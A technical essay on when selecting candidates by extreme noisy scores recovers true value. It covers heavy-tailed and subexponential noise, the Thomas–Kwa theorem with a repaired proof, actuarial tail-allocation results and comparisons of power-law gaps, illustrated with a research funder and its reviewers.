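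The hazard rate falls to 0, so the noise is long-tailed. But the ratio keeps reaching new highs instead of settling at 2, so the noise is not subexponential. When the ratio is 6, about two-thirds of the totals that reach t do so without either copy reaching t alone. This happens because each stretch of constant hazard rate lasts long enough for the noise to behave like an exponential variable. When two independent exponential variables with the same rate have a high total, every split of that total between them is equally likely.

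So a hazard rate that falls steadily to 0 doesn't guarantee a single big jump. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) credits Pitman with a necessary and sufficient condition for subexponentiality, published in 1980. *On convolution closure properties of subexponentiality approaching from densities* (2023) constructs two densities that are long-tailed but not subexponential, even though the sum of the two variables has a subexponential density.

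### Which term jumped?

When true value V and noise are subexponential with comparable tails, candidates with very high scores have either V close to the score and ordinary noise, or noise close to the score and ordinary V. The noise tail is nearly flat over the range of ordinary V, so candidates in that range all have nearly the same chance of passing the threshold t, and the second group has almost the same distribution of V as the whole population. As t rises, the mean V of the candidates who pass returns to the prior mean only if the first group's share of them shrinks faster than 1/t, because members of that group have V of about t. That share depends on the ratio of the two tail functions.

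Almost no candidates then have a true value near the expected one. For the Pareto pair at a score of exactly 100, V has a mean of 50 by symmetry, but only about one candidate in 800 has a true value between 40 and 60. With a Gaussian pair of equal variances, most candidates at a given score have true values close to the mean for that score.

A second review refines the funder's already roughly right estimate when errors are Gaussian, but when they follow a power law it can distinguish a proposal worth about 98 from one worth about 2. If the second reviewer's error is independent and has the same Pareto distribution, a proposal worth 2 has only about one chance in 2,300 of scoring 50 or more on the second review, whereas a proposal worth 98 is certain to.

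Bayesian statisticians face the same question when an outlier conflicts with their prior beliefs. *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes* (Andrade and Omey, 2012) gives sufficient conditions for the posterior to reject the conflicting source automatically. Someone who wants a robust estimate chooses the tails so that the posterior rejects the less credible source. A funder can't choose how proposals vary in value, but can sometimes choose how reviewers err, for instance by capping the score any one reviewer may give.

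## When one tail is much heavier than the other

If the funder's proposals have standard Gaussian true values and the reviewers make standard Cauchy errors, almost every very high score comes from a large error. The top ten of 1,000 proposals score above about 32, but their true values average 0.03. That average would be 1.88 if the errors were standard Gaussian, and 0 if the ten proposals were picked at random.

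Thomas and Kwa's main theorem says when the threshold mean falls all the way back to the prior mean. Let V and X be independent, and suppose that

- the noise X is subexponential,
- V has a finite mean, and
- for some p above 1, t^p · P(V ≥ t) / P(X ≥ t) → 0 as t grows.

Then E[V | S ≥ t] → E[V].

The noise doesn't need to have a mean, so the theorem covers Cauchy errors. The last condition requires the tail of V to be lighter than the noise tail by more than a factor of t. Gaussian or exponential true values satisfy it with any lognormal, stretched exponential or power-law noise. Two lognormals satisfy it if ln X has even slightly more variance than ln V, although when the difference is slight, the ratio may not start to fall quickly until the threshold is enormous. Two power laws satisfy it only if the tail index of V exceeds that of the noise by more than 1, and smaller gaps lead to other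 limits.

If the noise isn't heavy-tailed, a large gap between the tails isn't enough to bring the threshold mean back to the prior mean. For example, Gaussian true values have a far lighter tail than Laplace noise, but the threshold mean levels off at σ_V²/b above the prior mean.

### The proof

A candidate with true value v reaches the threshold with probability P(X ≥ t − v). Dividing by the chance for a candidate with a true value of 0 gives the weight

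Q(v) = P(X ≥ t − v) / P(X ≥ t),

which is 1 at v = 0 and never falls as v rises. The threshold mean is E[V · Q(V)] / E[Q(V)]. We want to show that the numerator tends to E[V] and the denominator to 1.

Let h be a flat window for the noise, meaning that h(t) goes to infinity and is at most t/2, but moving the threshold by h(t) barely changes the noise tail. We split the range of V at −h, h and t − h, and look at each piece's contribution to the numerator.

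For V below −h, the weight lies between 0 and 1, so the contribution from these values is no larger in absolute value than their contribution to E[|V|]. The latter tends to 0 as h grows, because V has a finite mean.

For V between −h and h, the noise tail is flat, so Q(v) is uniformly close to 1. The contribution from this range tends to E[V]. This step requires only that the noise is long-tailed.

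For V above t − h, we can only say that Q(v) is at most 1/P(X ≥ t), which is huge. Write M(u) for the part of E[V] that comes from values of at least u. Then

M(u) = u · P(V ≥ u) + ∫ P(V ≥ v) dv, with the integral running from u to infinity.

The tail condition makes the first term negligible compared with P(X ≥ u). In the integral, P(V ≥ v) is eventually below v^(−p) · P(X ≥ u), so the integral is at most P(X ≥ u) · u^(1−p)/(p − 1), which requires p > 1. So M(u)/P(X ≥ u) goes to 0. Setting u = t − h and using the flat window again shows that this piece vanishes.

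The range of V between h and t − h needs the most care. A candidate in this range needs noise of at least h to reach the threshold, so both terms are moderately large. Thomas and Kwa replace V by its upper limit t and then use a lemma to conclude that the probability of this event is negligible even compared with P(X ≥ t)/t. The lemma is false for some of the windows it allows. With tail functions v^(−4) and x^(−2) and h = ln t, the event includes all cases where V exceeds ln t and X exceeds t. Those cases have probability (ln t)^(−4) · t^(−2), which is far more than P(X ≥ t)/t = t^(−3).

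The theorem is still true, and a small change repairs the proof. Suppose V is sometimes positive, since otherwise this piece is empty. Let V* have the distribution of V with negative values removed and the rest reweighted in proportion to their size. Its tail function is M(v)/M(0), which we have just shown to be negligible compared with the noise tail. The contribution of the middle range is at most

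M(0) · P(V* ≥ h, X ≥ h, V* + X ≥ t) / P(X ≥ t).

The comparison used for the single-big-jump principle shows that this probability is at most K times the same probability for two independent copies of the noise, where K is the largest ratio of the two tail functions beyond h. K goes to 0, and for subexponential noise the probability for the two copies is already negligible compared with P(X ≥ t).

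The denominator, E[Q(V)], tends to 1. Values of V below h contribute an amount that tends to 1, for the same reasons as before. Once h is above 1, values above h contribute less to E[Q(V)] than to E[V · Q(V)], and we know their contribution to E[V · Q(V)] tends to 0.

The table shows the four pieces when the tail functions are v^(−4) for true value and x^(−2) for noise, both starting at 1, with t = 100 and h = 10.

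| Range of V | What controls it | Part of mean V before selection | Part of mean V after selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below −10 | finite mean of V | 0 | 0 |
| −10 to 10 | long-tailed noise | 1.3320 | 1.3361 |
| 10 to 90 | subexponential noise and the tail gap | 0.0013 | 0.0019 |
| Above 90 | the tail gap, with p above 1 | 0.000002 | 0.0138 |
| All values | | 1.333 | 1.352 |

This threshold keeps about one candidate in 9,700 and raises the mean true value by less than 0.02. Selecting the same fraction on V itself would raise the mean to 13.2. Three-quarters of the gain comes from candidates with true values above 90, who make up about one in 9,500 of those selected. At a threshold of 1,000, which about one candidate in a million reaches, the mean true value of those selected falls to 1.335.

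### Two levels of true value

When V is either 0 or 1, the theorem has a much shorter proof and a sharper form. Selection multiplies the odds that V = 1 by P(X ≥ t − 1)/P(X ≥ t), so as t grows, the share of candidates with V = 1 returns to its starting level, whatever that was, if and only if this ratio tends to 1. This happens exactly when the noise is long-tailed (Denrell and colleagues, Theorem 3). The definition of a long tail requires P(X ≥ t − c)/P(X ≥ t) to tend to 1 for every step c, but it is enough to check c = 1. The ratio for a step of 3, for example, is a product of three ratios for a step of 1, and a shorter step gives a ratio at least as close to 1 because P(X ≥ t) never rises as t increases.

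In the model of competing firms, this result depends on each firm keeping the same noise from round to round. If firms drew new noise in every round, the share of skilled firms would rise each time, even with Cauchy noise, because each round would be a new test of skill.

Denrell and colleagues need neither subexponential noise nor a condition comparing the tails, because their V has only two levels. Once h exceeds 1, no candidates have V between h and t − h or above t − h. The same is true of any bounded V for large enough h, so in all these cases long-tailed noise is enough to bring the threshold mean back to the prior mean.

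The threshold mean also tends to E[V] if V is unbounded but has a right tail no heavier than some exponential, as Gaussian, exponential and Laplace variables do. The tail of long-tailed noise falls more slowly than any exponential, so for every ε above 0 there is a constant C such that Q(v) is at most C · e^(εv) for all positive v and all large t. If ε is small enough, E[V · e^(εV)] over positive V is finite, so true values above a high cutoff add little to the numerator, however large t is. Q(v) also tends to 1 at each fixed v, which gives the limit E[V].

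In the other direction, the noise has to be long-tailed for the threshold mean to return, whatever the distribution of V, provided V isn't constant. Let R(v) = P(X ≥ t − v)/P(S ≥ t), so that the weights R(V) average 1. The threshold mean exceeds the prior mean by the covariance of V and R(V). For any two levels c < d, this covariance is at least

P(V ≤ c) · P(V ≥ d) · (d − c) · (R(d) − R(c)).

Choose c and d so that both probabilities are positive. If the excess vanishes, then R(d) − R(c) must go to 0. R(c) and R(d) can't both go to 0, because the selected candidates would then come almost entirely from the very top of V's range and their mean would stay above the prior mean. So R(d)/R(c) tends to 1. That ratio equals P(X ≥ t − d)/P(X ≥ t − c), so the noise is long-tailed.

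For Gaussian, exponential or Laplace true values, the threshold mean returns to the prior mean if and only if the noise is long-tailed. Subexponential noise and an explicit tail gap matter only when V has a tail heavier than exponential.

This also settles part of the conjecture by Denrell and colleagues that average skill eventually falls when skill has an increasing hazard rate and the noise has an eventually decreasing one. A variable with an increasing hazard rate has a tail no heavier than some exponential, so if the noise is long-tailed, average skill must fall back to its starting level, though perhaps not smoothly. The argument doesn't cover noise such as the inverse Gaussian, whose hazard rate decreases only to a positive constant.

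### When true value has the heavier tail

The theorem is about two independent terms and their sum, so V and X can exchange roles. If V is subexponential, the noise has a finite mean, and t^p · P(X ≥ t)/P(V ≥ t) → 0 for some p above 1, then

E[X | S ≥ t] → E[X].

The selected candidates have about the same average noise as all candidates, E[X], so their mean true value is their mean score minus E[X], with an error that vanishes as t grows. If the reviewer's errors average zero, the highest scores are right on average and need no shrinkage towards the mean.

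If we exchange the two distributions in the table, V has tail function v^(−2) and the noise has tail function x^(−4). Candidates who score at least 100 then have an average score of 198.7 and average noise of 1.35, so their mean true value is 197.3. Selecting the same fraction of candidates directly on V also gives 197.3. Before the exchange, when V had the lighter tail, selecting on the score captured less than 0.2% of the possible gain.

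As before, a heavier tail for true value doesn't guarantee that the expected noise at high scores tends to zero. Laplace true values have a heavier tail than Gaussian noise, but even when the noise has mean zero, its expected value at high scores tends to σ_X²/b, where σ_X² is the noise variance and b is the scale of V. A funder could still estimate true value at high scores by subtracting this constant, but would need to know both σ_X² and b.

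### The result for an exact score

Bayesian statisticians had a version of the theorem for a single exact score by 1973. The density of V given S = s is proportional to

f_V(v) · f_X(s − v) / f_X(s).

If the ratio of noise densities tends to 1 for every fixed v, this expression tends to f_V(v), the prior density. We must also show that no share of the probability moves to ever larger values of v as s grows.

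Philip Dawid's conditions secure both. Andrade and O’Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, restate them as follows, in the notation used here:

- over any fixed distance, the relative change in f_X becomes as small as one likes far enough out in the tail;
- for some constant M, far enough out, f_X never rises above M times an earlier value;
- if k(v) is the largest value of f_X(s − v)/f_X(s) over all scores s, then E[k(V)] is finite.

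The distribution of V given the score then tends to its prior distribution.

The tail gap comes from requiring k(V) to have a finite average. Suppose the noise density falls like x^(−ρ). At a score of s = v, the ratio compares the noise density at 0 with the density at v, so k(v) grows like v^ρ. If V also follows a power law, its density exponent must exceed ρ + 1 for E[k(V)] to be finite. Andrade and O’Hagan give conditions that are easier to check. The noise density should be positive and continuous, follow a power law in the tail, rise up to some point, and fall with a convex logarithm beyond some other point. V should either have a density exponent above ρ + 1 or be lighter-tailed than any power law. This is again a gap of more than 1 between the tail indices.

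As the score s grows, the distribution of true value V among candidates with that score can return to the prior even though its mean does not. The share of these candidates with V near s shrinks to zero, but their values are large enough that they can still move the mean. If V and the noise follow power laws whose tail indices differ by g, that share is of order s^(−g) and adds a term of order s^(1−g) to the mean. This term also shrinks to zero when g is above 1.

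This also works for some noise that does not follow a power law. Andrade and Omey give sufficient conditions for the wider long-tailed and subexponential classes.

For the mean true value to return to the prior mean, the noise must be more regular when we condition on an exact score than when we condition on the score exceeding a threshold. A noise density that is flat in Dawid's sense integrates to a long-tailed tail function, but a long-tailed distribution need not have a flat density. Let the noise have a density proportional to x^(−3) · (1 + ½ sin 2πx) for x ≥ 1, and let V be 0 or 0.5 with equal probability. At very high scores, the mean true value is about 0.125 when the score is a quarter above a whole number and about 0.375 when it is three-quarters above, so it never converges as the score rises. The mean given a score above a threshold still tends to the prior mean of 0.25, because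 the oscillations average out in the tail function.

### One Gaussian and one Cauchy

*Bayesian surprise*, a short post on unexpected observations, works through the two standard cases by finding the most likely true value at a given score. With standard Gaussian V and standard Cauchy noise, the density of V given a score of s is proportional to

e^(−v²/2) / (1 + (s − v)²).

Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

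v = 2(s − v) / (1 + (s − v)²).

For large s, the right-hand side is close to 2/s, so the most likely true value approaches 0 as s grows. The post leaves out the factor of 2, which halves the most likely value but doesn't change the limit.

If V is Cauchy and the noise is Gaussian, the density of V given a score s is proportional to e^(−(s−v)²/2) / (1 + v²) (the post omits the minus sign in the exponent). The most likely true value satisfies s − v = 2v/(1 + v²), so as s grows, the noise s − v goes to 0 and V is close to the score.

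The means behave in the same way. A Cauchy true value has no mean before selection, but it has one given the score, because the Gaussian noise density falls so fast.

| Exact score | Gaussian V, Gaussian noise | Gaussian V, Cauchy noise | Cauchy V, Gaussian noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.44 | 4.56 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.204 | 9.796 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.020 | 99.980 |

The last two columns add up to the score because swapping V and X turns one case into the other. In the third column, high scores carry almost no information about V. Under Cauchy noise, a candidate with a true value of 1 is 1.49 times as likely to score 10 as one with a true value of −1, and only 1.04 times as likely to score 100. Under Gaussian noise, the first candidate would be about 485 million times as likely as the second to score 10.

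For Gaussian V and Cauchy noise, the mean of V among all scores above a threshold is about half the mean of V at exactly that score, because it also averages over higher scores, which are less informative about V. A threshold of 10 keeps the top 3.2% of scores, and the mean of V among them is 0.10. Selecting the top 3.2% on V itself would give a mean of 2.24.

### When several reviewers agree

Whether a funder should trust an extreme score once several reviewers confirm it depends on the same comparison of tails. If n reviewers make independent errors with density exponent ρ and all give a score near s, all n errors must be large for V to be ordinary. Andrade and O'Hagan point out that the exponents of agreeing observations add up, so the explanation that V is ordinary has a density of order s^(−nρ), compared with f_V(s) for the explanation that V is close to s.

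If V follows a power law and enough reviewers agree on a high score, a high true value explains their agreement better than large errors do. With ten reviewers and Cauchy errors (ρ = 2), this is true whenever the density exponent of V is below 20.

If V is Gaussian, no fixed number of reviewers is enough at every score. Suppose ten reviewers with standard Cauchy errors all give a proposal exactly 5. Its most likely true value is 4.75. If they all give it 20, the most likely true value is 1.05, and if they all give it 100, it is 0.20. These results follow from the assumptions, but a funder who saw ten scores of 100 would do better to doubt that true value is Gaussian, or that the reviewers are independent, than to conclude that the proposal is ordinary.

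### Noise that multiplies true value

The return to the prior mean also depends on the noise being added to true value rather than multiplied by it. Suppose instead that V and X are positive and S = V · X. A candidate with true value v reaches the threshold t with probability P(X ≥ t/v). If the noise has tail index a, this probability is close to v^a · P(X ≥ t) at high thresholds. The candidate is then about v^a times as likely to be selected as one with true value 1, and raising the threshold further barely changes that ratio.

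Andrade and O’Hagan prove the exact-score version. If the noise density follows a power law and V has a finite moment slightly above order a, the distribution of V given a very high score tends to the prior distribution reweighted by v^a. They describe this as a partial rejection of the outlying observation. With enough moments, the mean true value levels off at

E[V^(a+1)] / E[V^a].

If V is exponential with mean 1 and is multiplied by noise with tail index 2, the mean of V given an extreme score tends to E[V³]/E[V²] = 6/2 = 3, three times the prior mean. If the same noise were added to V instead, the limit would be 1.

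The difference arises because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and power-law noise into noise with an exponential tail of rate a. The rule for exponential noise then reweights candidates by e^(a ln v) = v^a. For a multiplicative error to bring the distribution of V back to the prior, the logarithm of the error would have to be long-tailed, which requires the error's own tail to be heavier than every power law.

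## Comparable tails and partial recovery

When true value and noise both follow power laws with nearly the same tail index, selecting on extreme scores partly works. Some of the top scorers have very high true values, and the rest are ordinary candidates with large errors. As the selection threshold rises, the high-value candidates can become rarer among those selected, yet have true values large enough that the mean true value of the selected group keeps growing.

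Actuaries worked out most of the formulas, because insurers have the same problem with losses. An insurer with several lines of business wants to know how much each line loses on average when the total loss passes a high threshold. *Asymptotics for Risk Capital Allocations based on Conditional Tail Expectation* (Asimit, Furman and colleagues, 2011) studies this average as a way to divide an insurer's capital among its lines. If one line's loss is V and the other lines' combined loss is X, this average is the threshold mean.

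### Equal tail indices

Suppose that V and X have the same tail index a, with a above 1, and that P(V ≥ t)/P(X ≥ t) tends to a positive constant c. By the single-big-jump principle, one large term explains nearly every very high score. That term is V with probability

c/(1 + c).

A power-law variable that has passed t averages t · a/(a − 1). The candidates with a large error have ordinary true values, which add almost nothing on the scale of t. The threshold mean is therefore about

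t · a/(a − 1) · c/(1 + c).

Asimit and colleagues prove this for any number of terms. Instead of independence, they assume the weaker condition that when one term is extremely large, the others rarely are. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* quotes a lemma by Davis and Resnick that adds up the terms' tail ratios under the same condition.

Take noise with tail function x^(−2) from 1, and let V have the same distribution on half the scale. V reaches t as often as the noise reaches 2t, so c = 1/4. One high scorer in five then has a very high true value, and the threshold mean is about 2t/5, or 0.4t. At a threshold of 100, which one candidate in 7,800 reaches, the exact mean is 40.7. The selected candidates look like this:

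| True value | Share of those selected | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 20 | 79.6% | 1.0 |
| 20 to 60 | 0.1% | 33 |
| Above 60 | 20.3% | 196 |

Hardly anyone selected has a true value near the mean. The median true value is 0.82, only slightly above the median of 0.71 before selection. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* likewise explains that when V and X have the same heavy-tailed distribution, a high score comes almost entirely from one or the other, with even odds. If V and X are exponential with equal rates, the mean true value at a given score is also half the score, but every split of the score between V and X is equally likely.

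*Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations* (2009) makes this precise for independent terms with a common distribution. In the limit, conditioning on a large sum affects only the largest term, and the others keep their ordinary distribution. For power laws with tail exponent a, the largest term exceeds (1 + u) times the threshold t with probability close to (1 + u)^(−a). With a = 2, its median is 1.41t, but a few much larger values raise its mean to 2t.

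A funder who picks ten such proposals can expect two excellent ones. But there is an 11% chance (0.8^10) that all ten are ordinary, in which case their average true value will be near 1 instead of 40. The mean is a poor guide to the funder's results unless the funder selects over many rounds or can tell the two groups apart.

The formula also shows how much of the possible gain the score captures. If the funder selected the same fraction directly on V, the mean would be higher. The ratio of the two means tends to

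(c/(1 + c))^(1 − 1/a).

In the example, the fraction captured is √0.2, or about 45%, however strict the selection. The fraction was also constant in the Gaussian case, where it equaled the correlation between V and S. Here the correlation is undefined because both variances are infinite.

Better measurement raises c. Averaging the scores of n reviewers whose errors are independent with index a divides the chance of an extreme average error by n^(a−1), and so multiplies c by n^(a−1). With five reviewers in the example, c rises from 1/4 to 5/4. The share of high scorers who are truly excellent rises from 1/5 to 5/9, and the captured fraction from 45% to 75%. This is a large improvement, even though the averaged errors still have tail index a. The benefit shrinks as a approaches 1, because averaging then barely reduces the chance of an extreme error.

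### Unequal tail indices

Now let the noise have the heavier tail, so that a_V is above a_X. The share of high scorers with a very high true value then falls to zero, but how fast it falls matters. Asimit and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 gives, for independent terms,

E[V | S ≥ t] ≈ (E[V] · P(X ≥ t) + t · a_V/(a_V − 1) · P(V ≥ t)) / (P(X ≥ t) + P(V ≥ t)).

This is a weighted average over two groups. Candidates with a large error have the prior mean, and candidates with a large true value average t · a_V/(a_V − 1). If the two tail functions are t^(−a_V) and t^(−a_X), the second group's share is about t^(−(a_V − a_X)), and at high thresholds the formula simplifies to

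E[V | S ≥ t] ≈ E[V] + a_V/(a_V − 1) · t^(1 − (a_V − a_X)).

As t grows, the excellent candidates become rarer by a factor of t to the power of the gap between the indices, while their average value grows in proportion to t. If the gap is below 1, the growth in value outweighs the rarity, and the mean rises without limit. If the gap is above 1, the rarity outweighs the growth, and the mean returns to the prior mean. If the gap is exactly 1, the two effects cancel, and the mean settles above the prior mean.

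When a_V = 3 and a_X = 2.5, V reaches t = 100 a tenth as often as the noise does, and t = 10,000 a hundredth as often. So the chance that a high score comes from a large V is about 10% at the first threshold and about 1% at the second. The second term of the formula is 1.5 · √t, which is 15 at the first threshold and 150 at the second. The table compares this case with three others. In all four, V has tail function v^(−3) and prior mean 1.5, and both V and the noise start at 1.

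| Noise index | Gap | Share with very high V, t = 100 | Share, t = 10,000 | Threshold mean, t = 100 | Threshold mean, t = 10,000 | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 75 | 7,500 | none |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 9% | 1% | 14.9 | 150 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 1.67 | 1.52 | 1.5 |

In the second row, the mean rises tenfold between the two thresholds, while the median true value falls from 1.31 to 1.26, its value before selection. At t = 10,000, a funder who picks ten proposals has about a 90% chance of getting ten ordinary ones. Someone who can spread the risk over thousands of selections might still want the stricter threshold, but it would almost certainly not benefit a person who chooses only once.

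The mean true value of those selected can also grow without limit while selection captures a shrinking share of the possible gain. In this case, selecting the same fractions directly on V would give means of about 67 and 3,200, so selecting on the score captures 22% of the possible gain at the lower threshold and 5% at the higher one.

### Why the boundary is a gap of 1

*Conditional expectations given the sum of independent random variables* (Denuit, Ortega-Jiménez and Robert, 2025) derives the same three cases for an exact score. The intended application is a pool of people who share their losses, where each member pays the expected value of their own loss given the total.

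As in the proof for much heavier noise, let V* be V reweighted in proportion to its size. For a positive V, its density is v · f_V(v)/E[V], and

E[V | S = s] = E[V] · f_(V*+X)(s) / f_(V+X)(s),

where the two densities are those of V* + X and V + X. For power-law densities that vary smoothly, the density of a sum at a large s is close to the sum of the two densities. This gives

E[V | S = s] ≈ (s · f_V(s) + E[V] · f_X(s)) / (f_V(s) + f_X(s)).

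The extra factor of v makes the tail of V* exactly one unit of index heavier than the tail of V. The limit of the mean therefore depends on whether V* or the noise has the heavier tail. If V* does, the mean grows without bound, and if the noise does, the mean returns to E[V].

With equal indices, the exact-score formula gives a mean true value of about s · c/(1 + c). In the half-scale example that is 0.2s, half the corresponding threshold mean. The threshold mean is higher because candidates above a threshold usually score well above it.

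At a gap of exactly 1, the limit depends on details that don't affect the index, such as the scale of the noise. For two Pareto variables that start at the same point, Denuit and colleagues find that the exact-score mean tends to twice the prior mean, and the threshold mean has the same limit (3 in the table). When a_X = 2, doubling the scale of the noise makes an extreme error four times as likely. This cuts the 1.5 added to the prior mean to a quarter, so the limit drops to 1.875.

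Logarithmic factors also affect the limit. Denuit and colleagues give an example with log-gamma variables, whose densities are a power of s multiplied by a power of ln s. With a gap of 1, the mean tends to the prior mean, tends to twice the prior mean, or grows without limit, depending on which variable, if either, has the larger power of ln s. No realistic amount of data would show which case applies, so a fitted gap close to 1 leaves the limit undetermined.

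When the gap exceeds 1, the rule also gives how fast the mean true value of selected candidates returns to the prior mean as the threshold t rises. For the earlier pair with tail indices 4 and 2, the rule gives an excess over the prior mean of 1.33/t. At a threshold of 100 this is 0.013, while the exact excess is 0.018. Most of the difference comes from ordinary candidates, because those with slightly higher V are slightly more likely to pass. This effect adds about a_X · Var(V)/t when V has a finite variance, and it becomes the main term once the gap exceeds 2.

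Asimit and colleagues also allow some dependence between true value and error. Suppose that a candidate with true value v has h(v) times the average chance of an extreme error. Then E[V] in the formula becomes E[V · h(V)]. If the worse half of proposals average 1, the better half average 2, and extreme errors are three times as likely for the worse half, then h is 1.5 for the worse half and 0.5 for the better half. With a gap above 1, the threshold mean tends to 1.25. If errors were independent of true value, it would tend to the prior mean of 1.5, so this dependence makes extreme selection worse than choosing at random.

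### "Comparable" depends on the family

When one variable is a scaled-down copy of the other, their tails are comparable if they follow power laws, but not for every distribution. If V has r times the scale of the noise, the ratio of their power-law tails is c = r^a, which doesn't change with t but depends strongly on the index a. At half the scale, a large V accounts for one high score in five when a = 2, but only one in 65 when a = 6.

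For other heavy tails, even a modest difference in scale eventually removes true value from the explanation. Let the noise have tail function e^(−√t), and put V on half the scale. Then

P(V ≥ t)/P(X ≥ t) = e^(−√(2t) + √t) = e^(−0.414√t),

which goes to 0 faster than any power of t. The threshold mean returns to the prior mean. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* uses a half-scale pair of this kind to show how completely the heavier variable wins.

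The lognormal falls between these cases. Suppose ln V and ln X have the same variance σ², and V has r times the scale of X. The ratio of V's tail function to X's then falls roughly like t to the power −ln(1/r)/σ², and ln(1/r)/σ² acts like a gap between two tail indices. With σ = 1 and r = 1/2, this gap is 0.69, so as t grows, the share of truly excellent candidates vanishes but the mean true value grows without limit. With r = 1/4, the gap is 1.39, and the mean returns to the prior mean.

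The next table gives P(V ≥ t)/P(X ≥ t) when V has half the scale of the noise.

| Noise | Ratio at t = 100 | Ratio at t = 10,000 | Threshold mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power law, tail t^(−2) | 0.25 | 0.25 | grows like 0.4t |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 0.028 | 0.0012 | grows roughly like t^0.31 |
| Stretched exponential, tail e^(−√t) | 0.016 | 10^(−18) | returns to the prior mean |

The last two rows are similar at t = 100 and differ clearly only at much larger scores. A funder who knows only that errors are typically twice as large as real differences in quality therefore can't predict the effect of selecting extreme scores.

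Reducing how often V is large has a different effect from reducing its scale. Suppose half of all proposals are worth nothing, and the other half have true values distributed like the noise. Then c = 1/2 for every family in the table, and one in three high scorers is truly excellent. The threshold mean is about 2t/3 for power laws with index 2. It is about t/3 for the lognormal and the stretched exponential, because a variable with either of these tails, once above a high t, usually exceeds it by only a small fraction of t. Asimit and colleagues' Theorem 3.3 covers such tails, and its formula has no factor of a/(a − 1).

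So "half as good" can mean half as large or half as frequent. Under power laws, either one leaves the funder with a constant share of excellent proposals, but under a stretched exponential, only "half as frequent" does.

### The correlation within the selected group

El-Mhamdi and Hoang approach Pareto pairs through the correlation between V and S among the selected candidates. Their Theorem 5 requires both variances to be finite. Write g for the gap a_V − a_X, γ for the density exponent of V, and ε² for the noise variance divided by the variance of V. As the selection fraction q goes to 0, they state that the correlation

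- tends to 1 if g is below 0,
- behaves like −C · ε^(−(γ−1)/2) · q^(g/(2a_X)) if g is between 0 and 2,
- behaves like −D · q^(1/a_X)/ε if g is above 2,

where C and D are positive constants. They conclude that the correlation becomes negative whenever the noise has the heavier power-law tail. That would be hard to reconcile with a mean that grows without limit when g is below 1.

The sign of C resolves the conflict. In terms of the tail indices, C is a positive factor multiplied by

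a_V · a_X/((a_V − 1)(a_X − 1)) − a_V/(a_V − 2).

With density exponents of 4.5 for true value and 4 for noise, the tail indices are 3.5 and 3. The difference is 2.10 − 2.33 = −0.23, and multiplying by the positive factor of 0.76 gives C ≈ −0.18, so the correlation is positive. C is negative when the gap between the tail indices is below 1, zero when it is 1, and positive when it is above 1. The paper's proof that C is positive assumes a gap above 1, but the theorem applies the result to all gaps between 0 and 2.

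Two effects in C work in opposite directions. Candidates with a large V clear the threshold by less than candidates with a large error (their scores average 1.4t instead of 1.5t in this example), which lowers the correlation. But among the candidates with a large V, higher scores go with higher true values, which raises it. The second effect is larger here. If V and the noise both have a minimum of 1, the correlation is about 0.06 at a threshold of 100 and 0.02 at 10,000.

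The exact-score mean provides an independent check. If expected true value rises with the score everywhere above the threshold, V and S must covary positively among the selected. Denuit and colleagues plot the exact-score mean for a Pareto-type pair with the same density exponents, 4.5 and 4, and it rises over the whole plotted range of scores, 0 to 120. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own approximation for the threshold mean also grows without limit when the gap is between 0 and 1. Their theorem should therefore require the noise index to be lower by more than 1 for the correlation to become negative.

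The constant D has the right sign but seems too large. For gaps above 2, the paper's formula for the average score of selected candidates with a given true value implies a correlation closer to zero. D should then be 1/(a_X − 1). For density exponents of 7 and 3.5, this is 0.67, whereas the stated D is 2.16, about three times as large.

Theorem 5 leaves out equal indices. In that case the correlation neither vanishes nor approaches 1. If p = c/(1 + c) is the share of selected candidates with a very high true value, and a is above 2, a direct calculation gives the limit

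√(p / ((a − 1)² − p · a(a − 2))).

When the true value V and the noise are independent Pareto variables with index 3 and the same scale, the correlation between V and the score is 0.71 before selection and tends to 0.45 among the top scorers as the cutoff rises. If V has half the scale of the noise, the correlation among top scorers tends to 0.17.

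## True value that rises and then falls as selection tightens

When the noise is long-tailed and true value is bounded, or has a much lighter tail, the threshold mean ends at the prior mean. It also starts there, because a very low threshold lets everyone through. In between it has to rise and fall, since some thresholds always give a gain. For independent V and X, whatever their tails,

∫ P(S ≥ t) · (E[V | S ≥ t] − E[V]) dt = Var(V),

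where the integral runs over all thresholds.

The proof starts from the expression inside the integral, which is the covariance between V and passing the threshold. This covariance equals half the average, over random pairs of candidates with true values v and v′, of v − v′ times the difference in their chances of passing. At threshold t, that difference is P(X ≥ t − v) − P(X ≥ t − v′). The two terms are copies of one tail function shifted apart by v − v′, so the difference integrates to v − v′ over all thresholds, for any noise. Integrating the covariance therefore gives half the average of (v − v′)², which is Var(V). The noise affects only how this total is spread across thresholds.

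Raising the threshold slightly above t removes the candidates who score exactly t. If their average true value is lower than the whole group's, the threshold mean rises, and if it is higher, the threshold mean falls. The threshold mean therefore peaks where it equals the exact-score mean at t.

The mean true value of those selected can fall even when the noise is bounded and so has no heavy tail. Heinsalu (2019), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening*, gives an example with true values between 0 and 1. The noise is uniform between 0 and 1 two-thirds of the time and exactly 2 otherwise. At a threshold of 1, a candidate with true value v passes with probability (1 + 2v)/3, so better candidates are more likely to pass. At a threshold of 2, candidates pass only if their noise is 2, whatever their true value, so the mean true value of those who pass equals the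 prior mean. If true values are uniformly distributed, this mean is 0.58 at a threshold of 1 and 0.50 at a threshold of 2, then climbs to 1 as the threshold approaches 3.

Lagziel and Lehrer showed that for every bounded V, some noise makes a higher cut-off worse than a lower one. Heinsalu later strengthened this result by showing that a single noise distribution has this effect for every V on the same interval, and that the higher cut-off worsens the whole distribution of true value, not just its mean.

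### One careless review in a hundred

Suppose the funder's proposals have standard Gaussian true values. In 99% of reviews, the error is Gaussian with variance 1. In the other 1%, the reviewer is careless and the error is Gaussian with variance 100. Statisticians call this mixture contaminated noise. The funder can't tell which reviews are careless, and carelessness is independent of a proposal's true value.

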